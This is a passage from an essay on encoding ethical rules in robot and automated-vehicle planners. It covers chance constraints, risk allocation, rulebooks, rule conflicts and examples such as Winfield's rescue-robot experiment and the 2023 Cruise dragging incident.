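Foot rejected the assumption behind the paradox. She argued that people understand the best outcome only as the one a benevolent person would favour among those that can be reached justly. On that view, nobody can establish that one fall is better than two before asking whether justice allows the robot to cause the one fall. Brown similarly suggests that opponents of consequentialism should deny that there is any such thing as "the good" for everyone to maximise.

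The appeal to the victim applies to robots better than the appeal to responsibility. The third patient has much the same complaint whether a machine or a porter knocks her over for the sake of others. But a robot has no moral innocence of its own to preserve, and a hospital that owns all three robots is arguably responsible for every fall. Even someone who finds the constraint irrational could accept it for a practical reason. The robot is likely to have much stronger evidence that it will hit the patient in front of it than that two other machines are about to hit patients elsewhere.

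### Limits on averages

The training problem described earlier, in which a robot seeks the highest total reward under a limit on total cost, is called a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the robot's action. Because the limit applies to an average, there may be no fixed penalty that produces the best policy.

Suppose the hospital permits an average of 1 fall in 10,000 meetings, and squeezing past always carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fall. The robot can squeeze past in one meeting out of ten and wait in the rest, which reduces the average delay from 3 to 2.8. But a maximising robot squeezes past every time if a fall costs less than 2,000 units, and always waits if it costs more. At exactly 2,000 the two options are equally good, so the robot has no reason to squeeze past in one meeting out of ten rather than at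 any other rate.

Engineers can solve this by raising the multiplier whenever the robot uses more than its allowance of risk and lowering it whenever the robot uses less. Suppose the multiplier starts at 1,950, rises by 900 after the robot squeezes past and falls by 100 after it waits. The robot squeezes past, which raises the multiplier to 2,850. It then waits nine times, until the multiplier is back at 1,950, and squeezes past again. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a method of this type works in general if the multiplier is part of the state that the robot uses to choose its actions.

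The cost now reflects how much risk the robot has recently taken rather than how bad a fall is. The robot's behavior would also look strange to patients, because it would expose every tenth person to a risk it refuses to impose on the other nine.

### The price of morality

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), replaces the limit on cost with a moral principle. Their system has a model of the task, which contains no ethics, and a separate "ethical context" with the information a moral theory needs, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle classifies every policy as moral or immoral, and the robot looks for the moral policy that does the task best. They prefer this to altering the objective because small changes in an objective can have large and unpredictable effects, and because blending ethics into the objective means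 converting moral failings into the units of the task.

They wrote simple principles for three theories:

- For divine command theory, a policy must have no chance of reaching a forbidden state.
- For prima facie duties, the expected total penalty for neglected duties must stay within a tolerance.
- For virtue ethics, the robot may only take actions that match examples of good conduct.

Standard linear programming can find the best policy under each principle. The version for duties limits an expected total, so it may permit a serious breach that is rare enough. All three apply to whole sequences of actions, unlike a runtime filter, which checks one action at a time. A robot using any of them could therefore avoid entering a corridor where it would later have no permitted way past a patient.

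Svegliato and colleagues also define a "price of morality", which is the most task value the robot loses in any state by obeying the principle. If the corridor robot's task is only to avoid delay, it loses 2 units by obeying the rule with ordinary medicine and 10 with urgent medicine, so the price of morality is 10. Dividing the two losses by the risk limit of 1 in 10,000 gives 20,000 and 100,000, the penalties that had the same effect as the rule. The measure leaves out the patients who would have fallen without the rule, so a utilitarian shouldn't treat it as the total good lost.

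In driving simulations, Svegliato and colleagues found that their method produced the best behaviour that met a set of moral requirements. This is weak evidence, because the optimiser can only return behaviour that meets those requirements. In their more informative user study, experts in planning and robotics made fewer errors and needed less time with the method than when they modified the decision-making model directly. This supports keeping rules separate from the objective, at least compared with this simple alternative.

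### Requirements that no reward can express

In reinforcement learning, the reward for each step normally depends only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward of this kind can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It therefore can't express "deliver as fast as possible while keeping falls below a limit", except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. The same is true of "avoid falls first, and consider speed only to break ties".

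Skalse and Abate compare their result with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. A robot that maximises a single reward therefore has to combine its objectives much as a utilitarian combines people's interests.

Skalse and Abate's result depends on a demanding definition, under which a reward must rank all policies correctly. It is easier to make one chosen policy score highest. If that policy has a definite action for each state, engineers can reward those actions and nothing else, but they must already know what the robot should do in every state. Skalse and Abate defend their definition by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

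Requirements about what a robot *could* do are also hard to express as rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example "always be able to return to the start", and a hospital might similarly want a robot to always have room to back away.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward even under a less demanding definition. Suppose the corridor has two halves, and the robot may keep left or keep right but must not switch sides. Left-left and right-right would each have to earn more than left-right and right-left. But the two acceptable routes together cover each side of each half once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore earn the same total, so the acceptable routes can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

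This argument assumes that the robot's state records only which half of the corridor it is in. If the state also records which side the robot took in the first half, the engineers can penalise switching sides. To enforce a limit on total cost, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds a running total of past costs to the state and penalises the robot when the total exceeds the limit. With a large enough finite penalty, every optimal policy meets the limit on average, and with an infinite penalty, every run has to meet it. However, the engineers must decide in advance which facts about the past the robot needs to remember, and each one multiplies the number of states it has to learn about.

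## What does a ban on harm mean when the robot is never certain?

The corridor robot's rule forbids actions with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of knocking a patient over, which is a weaker demand than never knocking one over. A rule against any chance at all would leave the robot unable to move, because a patient could always stumble into its path. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) similarly points out that driving always carries some risk.

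Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers how an absolute ban on a kind of act, such as breaking promises, could apply when the agent is unsure whether an act is of that kind. If the ban covers every act with any chance of breaking a promise, it forbids almost everything, because almost any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten making. If it covers only acts that the agent is certain would break a promise, it hardly ever applies, because people are almost never certain. The remaining option is to forbid acts whose probability of breaking a promise is above some threshold between zero and certainty.

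Engineers call a threshold of this kind a chance constraint:

P(gᵢ(*x*, *u*) > 0) ≤ δ

As before, gᵢ is positive if the plan would break rule *i*. P is the probability, given what the robot knows, and δ is the limit.

Engineers often turn this formula into a rule about distance. Suppose the robot's errors in estimating its gap from the patient follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. About 1 time in 10,000, the true gap is more than 37 centimetres (3.72 standard deviations) smaller than the estimate, so a robot that plans a gap of 37 centimetres has about that chance of touching her. If a better sensor halved the standard deviation, the robot could plan a gap of 19 centimetres with the same risk.

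### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that thresholds lead to contradictory advice, using a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are going down separate slopes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. Under the moral theory in question, you should shoot a skier who means to kill, but you must never shoot one who doesn't know of the danger.

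Suppose the theory permits shooting a skier if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%, and each of two skiers independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. The theory then permits each shot on its own, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 2 × 0.08 − 0.08², or about 15%.

If the theory judged each shot separately, its verdict would depend on the number of bullets used. A good enough marksman might kill both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a 15% risk, so the theory would forbid it while permitting the same two deaths with two bullets.

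The corridor robot has the same problem. The rule allows it to pass one patient at a risk of 0.8 in 10,000 and then another at the same risk. But if the two patients stand side by side and the robot passes both in one movement, the risk is 1.6 in 10,000 and the rule forbids the movement.

The risk also adds up quickly. If the robot makes 200 passes a day, each at the limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall, it makes 73,000 a year and can expect to cause 7.3 falls. Its chance of causing none that year is about 1 in 1,500. To hold the chance of any fall in a year to 1 in 100, the hospital would have to lower the limit to about 1 in 7 million per pass. According to the bell curve, the robot could achieve this by planning a gap of 51 centimetres instead of 37. An extra 14 centimetres seems too little to make the robot 700 times safer, which is a reason to doubt the bell curve here.

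The risk a threshold allows also depends on how engineers divide up the robot's activity. If they apply the limit of 1 in 10,000 to each tenth of a second instead of each pass, a five-second pass could carry a risk of about 1 in 200. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) raises a similar objection to ignoring possibilities below some probability threshold, because what an agent does then depends on how it describes the world. A robot that ignored any collision with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance might take account of "hits the patient" but ignore both "hits her left side" and "hits her right side".

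### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold by basing it on what each individual can rightly object to. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because neither has more than an 8% chance of being wronged. The 15% chance that at least one of them is wronged doesn't rule out shooting, they argue, because no individual faces that risk and could object to it.

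This proposal is practical for a hospital. Suppose a patient stays for five days and the robot passes her four times a day. At the old limit, those 20 passes would give her about a 1 in 500 chance of a fall. To keep her risk for the whole stay to 1 in 10,000, the robot must keep the risk from each pass to 1 in 200,000. The hospital could then expect a fall about every three years. But a cleaner whom the robot passes 50 times a day, 220 days a year, would still have about a 5% chance of a fall each year, so she would need a stricter limit.

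As Huemer points out, the problem of the forbidden pair can also return within one person's life. In the cleaner's case, each pass may be within her limit even though a year's passes together exceed it.

Huemer's other objection is more damaging. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a just war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The limit forbids the shot but permits destroying a city, because no civilian in the ten cities has more than a 10% chance of being killed.

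Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a case with even smaller individual risks. If you drive to the shops, your car will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person, who could be anyone on Earth. Each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, far below any sensible limit, but it would still be wrong to drive there for new running shoes.

### A limit for the whole mission

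Engineers can instead limit the probability of a violation at any point in a mission, such as a delivery. The exact probability is hard to calculate, because what happens at one moment affects the next. But the chance of at least one fall is never more than the sum of the chances at each stage, so the robot can stay within a total limit Δ by dividing it into shares:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

Choosing how to divide the risk limit is called risk allocation. Suppose a delivery has a risk limit of 10 in a million and passes through a wide hall and a narrow doorway.

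| Allocation | Risk in the hall | Risk at the doorway | Time in the hall | Time at the doorway | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 in a million | 5 in a million | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s |
| Uneven | 1 in a million | 9 in a million | 22 s | 25 s | 47 s |

A small risk is enough in the hall, where there is plenty of room. At the doorway, a larger share lets the robot go through a gap instead of waiting. A planner can find this allocation by starting with equal shares, then moving unused risk to the stages where the limit is slowing the robot down.

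The planner must also keep track of the risk it has already taken. If it makes a new plan every second and allows each plan the full risk limit for the mission, the limit no longer restricts the mission's total risk.

Huemer considers the same idea in ethics, as a threshold for whole sequences of acts, and finds it far too strict in the long run. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the permitted risk, they will almost certainly punish somebody innocent over millions of trials, so the threshold forbids the whole system. If the threshold covers only each agent's own acts, one jury might need to be 95% sure of a defendant's guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because its members have already convicted someone who might have been innocent.

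A robot with a yearly allowance would treat patients in much the same way. After a busy spring, it might refuse in December to pass a patient it would have passed in March. If the hospital's whole fleet shared one allowance, each robot would have to become more cautious whenever the hospital bought another.

### Changing the act or capping the benefit

Both kinds of limit assume that a theory of duty must handle risk with numbers. Tenenbaum disagrees. He thinks moral rules apply to kinds of act, and that risk can change what kind of act someone is performing. Only a very significant good can justify endangering a person's life, while a small good can justify a trivial risk. Probability alone doesn't determine the kind of act. Tenenbaum says he shoots so badly that a passenger in his car may be more likely to die than a man he fires at from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as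 endangering someone's life.

This is hard to program. A planner needs either a number or a list of forbidden manoeuvres, but Tenenbaum thinks the boundaries between kinds of act are vague. He is also attracted to the principle that a tiny difference in risk can't make an impermissible act permissible. A chance constraint with a limit of 1 in 10,000 breaks this principle, because it forbids a risk of 1.01 in 10,000 and permits a risk of 0.99 in 10,000.

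Tenenbaum's account of repeated risks is more useful. A man takes his dog to work at a large company, where an unknown colleague is allergic to dogs. She would react only if she were stuck in a lift with the dog, which is so unlikely that it is permissible for him to bring it. Then the company makes him its lift operator, and he and the dog ride up and down all day. Each trip is as safe as before, but the total risk is now significant. Tenenbaum holds that committing to a series of acts is a different act from any in the series, and that it can be wrong even if each of them would be permissible alone.

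The corridor robot is in the same position as the lift operator. It may be permissible for the robot to pass this patient now and still wrong for the hospital to install a machine that will do so 73,000 times a year. If so, the hospital should assess the total yearly risk when it decides whether to use the robot, and the controller can apply a fixed risk limit to each pass, set low enough to keep the yearly total acceptable. With a fixed limit, the robot would treat patients in December the same way as patients in March.

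In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that deontologists should develop a decision theory of their own. Engineers already build artificial agents on probability and decision theory, and he warns that without a deontological version, the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposal, developed by Lazar with Chad Lee-Stronach, that caps how much the benefits of an act can count. Suppose saving lives counts as a gain of at most 100 units, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Then nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person to save any number of others, but one may run up to a 10% risk of doing so if the benefit is large enough. For the corridor robot, if the benefit of speed were capped at 10 units and a fall counted as a loss of 100,000, the highest permissible risk of a fall would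 be 1 in 10,000.

The proposal doesn't solve the problem of repetition. If the ceiling applies to each delivery separately, the robot could still cause 7.3 falls a year. If it applies to all the year's deliveries combined, the robot becomes extremely cautious as it approaches the ceiling, since further deliveries add almost nothing.

Huemer would give up the absolute ban. If breaking a duty for certain has a finite weight W, then a probability *p* of breaking it has a weight of *p* × W. Two passes then count twice as much as one, whether the robot makes them in one movement or two. W can be large enough that only extreme circumstances outweigh it. But this is again the same as giving falls a very high penalty, so it does not suit a hospital that wants some risks never to be traded off.

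### The freezing robot

A chance constraint can also make a robot too cautious to be useful. Its predictions of where people will be become less certain the further ahead they extend. Suppose the error in a walking patient's predicted position has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres after one second, 40 after two and 60 after three. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, a patient who takes up half a metre and a robot 60 centimetres across can have at most 1.3 metres between them as they pass.

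| Seconds ahead | Gap needed for 1 in 10,000 | Gap needed for 1 in 7 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 m | 1.03 m |
| 2 | 1.49 m | 2.06 m |
| 3 | 2.23 m | 3.08 m |

The robot can plan a path past someone it will meet in one second, but not past someone it will meet in two. It therefore stops, although the corridor has plenty of room and a porter would walk through. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. The ban still permits stopping here, unlike in situations where every option breaks a rule, but the robot can't deliver medicine if it stops for everyone.

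Better predictions help, and so do new readings, each of which reduces the robot's uncertainty. Trautman and Krause argued that this isn't enough in a crowd. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone would walk in its absence might find no gap wide enough to pass through. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a robot that predicts each person's path separately from its own doesn't account for this.

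To fix this, they predicted everyone's movements together, including the robot's. The model starts with separate predictions and then lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come close together. Suppose the patient is equally likely to keep to the middle of the corridor or move to the side, and the robot is heading for a space beside her that is too small unless she moves. If the model makes the combination in which they collide 100 times less likely, the predicted chance that she moves aside rises from 50% to about 99%.

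A 1% chance of a collision is still 100 times the robot's limit. The robot can start forward slowly, watch whether she makes room, and stop if she doesn't, roughly as a considerate porter would. But this depends on the patient's cooperation, and the robot may wrongly expect the same from people who can't easily move aside, such as a blind visitor or a man on crutches. A robot that expects people to get out of its way can also force them to, and it wouldn't break a rule against collisions by making an old woman back up against the wall without touching her.

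### Sharing out the risk

The uneven allocation of risk saved 13 seconds by exposing whoever was at the doorway to nine times the risk faced by whoever was in the hall. A limit on total risk permits this. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks that people may expose someone to a risk only if society shares out such risks fairly and she herself gains from the arrangement. Exposing most patients would probably pass this test, since the robot also brings their medicine, but it is less clear that exposing the cleaner would.

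Philosophers who base morality on rules that nobody could reasonably reject disagree about whether to consider people's objections before or after it is clear who gets hurt. Before any accident, a patient might well accept a 1 in 10,000 risk for faster deliveries. Afterwards, about seven patients a year could object that they broke a hip so that thousands of others could get their medicine slightly sooner.

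Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp tried to build fairness into a car's planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Their algorithm combines five principles: minimising overall risk, prioritising the worst-off, treating people equally, accounting for responsibility, and keeping risk within an acceptable maximum. They believed it was the first planner for general traffic to follow the recommendations of a European Commission expert group.

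An invented example shows why a planner might need several principles. A car can take three paths, and each figure is the risk to one person, accounting for both the probability and the severity of an injury.

| Path | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total | Highest risk | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 0 |

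Path A has the lowest total risk, but the cyclist bears most of it. Path C treats everybody equally but is worse than path B for all three people, so equality can hardly be the only principle. If the planner adds up the last three columns, paths A, B and C score 22, 19 and 24, and it chooses path B. If the engineers triple the weight on the total, path A scores 40 and path B 41, so the car would take path A. A maximum acceptable risk of 6 per person would rule out path A whatever the weights.

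So the planner combines the two designs by limiting each person's risk and using a cost function for the rest. Goodall mentions a precedent that Hansson noticed in radiation protection, where guidelines require a justification for any exposure, keep the overall harm low, and limit each person's dose.

Huemer's objection about the ten cities still applies to the mixture. If the limit applies first, it removes the option with a 10.1% risk to one man before the planner compares totals. Engineers could avoid this by replacing the limit with a large penalty, but then the cyclist would no longer be absolutely protected.

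Goodall describes a case that tests the principle of responsibility. An automated car has stopped at a crossing, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 miles an hour. The automated car can move into the next lane, but the driver may then hit a pedestrian on the crossing. If it stays where it is, it absorbs much of the impact and its passenger probably gets whiplash. A utilitarian car would stay, even if the collision would paralyse the passenger, as long as the pedestrian would otherwise die. Goodall expects most people to find that unacceptable. A planner could give less weight to the distracted driver's safety because he caused the danger, but that doesn't help it choose between the passenger and the pedestrian, neither of whom did anything wrong.

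Somebody also has to choose the maximum acceptable risk, and according to the encyclopedia, any particular figure looks arbitrary. As a starting point, the Commission's experts proposed that automated vehicles should not increase physical harm to their users, or to the other road users they meet, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving (reported in Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics of automated vehicles*). Because the comparison covers both groups, a manufacturer can't make its passengers safer at the expense of pedestrians. A hospital could similarly count how often porters with trolleys knock people over, and require the robot to do no worse for patients, visitors or staff.

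### When the probabilities are wrong

A chance constraint limits the probability that the robot calculates, which may differ from the true one. The bell curve made a 700-fold improvement look easy because it treats very large errors as almost impossible, but real sensors sometimes make them. Suppose the robot's vision system misses a patient in 1 pass out of 100,000, perhaps because she is partly hidden by a linen trolley, and a tenth of these misses end in a fall. That alone gives a risk of 1 in a million, seven times the stricter limit. Planning a wider gap doesn't help, because the robot hasn't detected anyone to keep away from.

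The hospital also cannot easily check the stricter limit by experience. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 passes without a fall, which would take one robot 150 days. For 1 in 7 million, it would need about 22 million passes, which would take 300 years.

Errors also undermine attempts to share risk fairly. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) discusses an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben that compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and picks the action with the highest minimum. Keeling objects that a car may not know how many people are involved in a collision, let alone their chances of surviving it. A planner that protects the worst-off person will protect the wrong one if the person in most danger is a child it hasn't detected.

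The maximising robot depends on the same sensors, so its calculation also leaves out any patient they miss. Smaller errors change the two designs' decisions at different levels of risk. If a fall is weighted at 1,000 and the medicine is ordinary, the maximising robot switches from passing to waiting at a risk of 1 in 500, and the constrained robot switches at 1 in 10,000. If the estimated risk is 1 in 20,000 but the true risk is 1 in 2,000, both robots pass, but only the constrained robot would have waited if it had the right figure.

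## What should the robot do when every option breaks a rule?

A situation is infeasible when every option breaks a rule. For example, a patient is walking straight towards the corridor robot, which has a linen trolley behind it and a fire doorway beside it. The robot's rules forbid it to come within half a metre of anyone, to hit equipment, or to block a fire door. If it stays where it is, the patient will soon be too close. If it backs away, it hits the trolley, and if it moves aside, it blocks the door.

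A planner that treats all three rules as hard constraints will find no plan here, but the motors still need a command. Gerdes and Thornton point out that each added constraint makes such situations more likely, since a new rule can only remove plans from the permitted set. Suppose a robot considers five plans, and each rule independently has a 10% chance of excluding any given plan. With one rule, the chance that no plan is permitted is 1 in 100,000. It rises to about 1% with five rules, 12% with ten, and 52% with twenty. Real rules overlap, so the true figures would differ, but they would still rise as rules were added. This is a concern for robot constitutions that are hundreds of lines long.

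### The blocked lane

Most conflicts between rules are much less dramatic than choosing whom to hit. In Gerdes and Thornton's simulation of a blocked lane, the car that was never allowed to cross lane boundaries stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there. The situation is technically feasible because stopping breaks no rule, but the car can't do what its passengers want.

With soft boundaries, the car can go round the obstacle, and the penalty for crossing each boundary determines which side it takes. Where the road allows passing, the penalty for crossing the left boundary is low, so the car uses the oncoming lane if it is clear. Where the car can't see far enough ahead to detect oncoming traffic in time, Gerdes and Thornton keep that penalty high and let the car use the shoulder on the right, either at speed or only after stopping.

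Setting these penalties takes some care. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each second of standing still and 20 for crossing the line, and the car plans 10 seconds ahead. Waiting adds up to 10, which is less than 20, so the car waits. Ten seconds later the comparison comes out the same, and the car never moves. The engineers must either set the penalty for crossing below 10 or make the penalty for waiting grow the longer the car has already waited.

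### Weights and strict priority

The usual way to soften a constraint is to add a slack variable, *s*, which measures how far a plan breaks the rule:

minimise J(*u*) + Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ subject to gᵢ(*x*, *u*) ≤ *s*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ ≥ 0

If the weights *w* are high enough, the robot keeps every *s* at zero whenever it can. When it can't, the weights determine which rule it breaks and how badly. The corridor robot's three options might look like this:

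| Action | Too close to the patient by | Equipment hit | Fire door blocked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 20 cm | 0 | 0 s |
| Back away | 0 cm | 1 | 0 s |
| Move into the doorway | 0 cm | 0 | 30 s |

Suppose the penalty is 100 units per centimetre of breach, 1,000 per piece of equipment hit, and 10 per second of blocking the door. The three actions then have penalties of 2,000, 1,000 and 300, so the robot moves into the doorway. If the patient is likely to stand there talking for five minutes, the penalty for the doorway rises to 3,000 and the robot backs into the trolley instead.

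Under strict priority, the engineers rank the rules without assigning them weights. The robot finds the plans that break the first rule least, then compares only those plans on the second rule, and so on. If the ranking follows the order of the columns, the robot moves into the doorway no matter how long it will have to stay there. Planners that work this way are called minimum-violation planners.

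Strict priority guarantees that the robot will never breach the top rule for convenience, however great. But it rules out trivial breaches just as firmly. If moving into the doorway left the robot 1 centimetre too close to the patient, it would crash into the trolley instead. With the weights, the doorway would carry a penalty of 400 and the robot would still choose it. Engineers can reduce the problem by counting only breaches above a minimum size, though they then have to choose that minimum.

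### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a more flexible ranking that they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. They don't use the concept of infeasibility, arguing that sometimes every outcome is terrible and the car must still pick the least terrible one.

In Censi and colleagues' system, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance. How the function measures a breach affects what the robot does after breaking the rule. If a speed-limit rule gives 0 for obeying the limit and 1 for exceeding it, a car that has to speed for a moment can't improve its score by slowing down again. If the rule counts the time spent above the limit, the car slows down as soon as it can. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic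 energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will at least brake.

A rulebook ranks rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle and has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle |
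|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| C: cross the line | No | Yes | No |
| D: cross the line on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

They rank the rule against being blocked highest and the rule preferring short paths lowest. The lane and clearance rules fall in between, with neither ranked above the other. Path A is then the worst of the four, although Gerdes and Thornton's car with hard boundaries had to take it. Path C beats path D because it is shorter. Neither B nor C ranks above the other, so the developers can choose between them. If they later rank the lane rule above the clearance rule, the car squeezes past, and with the reverse ranking it crosses the line.

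This partly solves the problem of growing lists of rules. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom of the ranking never reverses an existing strict preference between outcomes. A country could therefore safely add its own rules below those of an international rulebook. Adding a rule higher up can reverse such a preference, and adding a hard constraint can leave the car with no plan.

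The order of the rules can still be objectionable. In another example, the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. With only those two rules, a car would run over somebody who had stumbled into its lane rather than scrape an oncoming vehicle. The designers could prevent this by adding a higher-ranked rule against injuring people, but the car would then have to predict injuries again.

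### Duties that follow a breach

Human laws often specify what people must do after breaking them. For example, a driver must not hit a parked car, but one who does must stop and leave a name. Ordinary constraints don't include duties that arise from a breach. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic designed for legal reasoning, in which one rule can override another and breaking a rule can create a new duty.

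A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine squares, and the middle square is normally off limits. A green sign overrides this ban and permits the cube to enter. A red sign requires the cube to be in the middle square, which contradicts the ban, and a further rule then requires the robot to stop moving. If the cube is in the middle square illegally, the robot must move it to the nearest legal square.

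Waldner and colleagues compared three designs, each in 400 runs. The first ignored the law. The second applied a penalty for each illegal move, equal to half a square's worth of progress towards the goal. The third removed illegal moves from its plans. The table shows the results for the ban on the middle square.

| Design | Cube reached the goal | Whole cube stayed out of the middle |
|---|---|---|
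| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Pays a price for breaches | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Removes illegal moves | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The designs differed even more clearly when duties contradicted each other. When the rule required the robot to stand still, the design that removed illegal moves always did, the one that penalized them did 38% of the time, and the one that ignored the law never did.

Waldner and colleagues also changed the law partway through a run. When the new rule took effect, the cube was in the middle square in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of those, it had entered with permission that the change withdrew, so the robot was now in breach even though it had broken no rule by entering. Because of the duty to leave, the cube was out by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases.

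Such duties work badly if the robot can't tell whether it has broken a rule. The robot had to estimate the cube's position from camera images, and of the 129 times that the third design's duty to leave took effect, 68 were false alarms. The robot obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs when it relied on the camera, and in 93% when Waldner and colleagues gave it the true position. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised the figure for the camera runs to 88.7%.

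### Two people heading for a hole

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from letting a person come to harm through inaction, so when two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one, every option breaks the law. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested what a real robot does in that position, using other small wheeled robots in place of the people.

The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The stand-ins couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it. The rescuer could detect it, and every half-second it simulated about 30 possible actions, each 10 seconds into the future. If all its actions were equally safe for the stand-in, it chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose whichever was least dangerous for the stand-in, even if this meant a near-collision. It couldn't pull a stand-in back,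 but it could make one turn away by driving into its path.

With one stand-in, the robot succeeded in rescuing it in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in at the same distance from the hole and ran the experiment 33 times.

| Stand-ins rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The rescuer had time to save at least one stand-in. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post about the experiment that in the 14 failures, it started towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other, and kept changing course until it was too late to save either. When it did save a stand-in, it was often because small differences in starting position or timing made one danger appear first.

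The designers left out any rule for choosing between the two because they wanted a balanced dilemma and thought that ethicists, rather than engineers, should write such a rule. But a robot can avoid this failure without a theory of whom to save. Under almost any ethical theory, saving one at random would be better than saving neither. A reader of Winfield's post quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots settle a tie at random and then stick to the choice. Engineers could get a similar effect by having the rescuer change targets only if the other stand-in's danger is greater by some margin.

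*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) supports the value of sticking to a task. It compares five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle on the same 1,000 random maps. A user assigns the vehicle one victim to rescue, but it may come across four others. Every victim has a deadline, the vehicle can carry two people, and a rule forbids it to enter hazardous areas. In one version, entering a hazardous area also delays the vehicle. The table gives results for the version without this delay, where breaking the rule has no practical disadvantage.

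| Design | Rescues others on the way | Avoids hazards | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81% |
| Utilitarian and deontic | Yes | Yes | 51% |
| Dutiful | Only if the assigned victim can still be saved | Yes | 81% |

The dutiful design rescued an average of 1.54 victims per run and the utilitarian-deontic design 1.36, so keeping the promise to the assigned victim also saved more people. This is only weak evidence against utilitarianism, because the formula for deciding on a detour scores the situation at the moment the vehicle picks up the extra victim. If the detour makes the assigned victim die ten minutes later, the formula doesn't count that death. A utilitarian with a longer time horizon would often keep the promise because doing so leads to a better result.

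The comparison between the amoral and deontic designs is more awkward for defenders of rules. The ban on hazards led to the loss of almost one in five assigned victims in Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' simulation, where hazards did no damage. In a real fire, the vehicle might burn with its passengers aboard, which is presumably why someone would write the rule.

### When stopping goes wrong

Stopping is the most common fallback action. It's easy to program and usually safe for a slow machine, but two events in San Francisco show its limits for cars.

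On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over after a minor bump clears the road for others, so the rule was reasonable for the crash the software had inferred. But with a person under the car, the only acceptable action was to stay still. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change the software.

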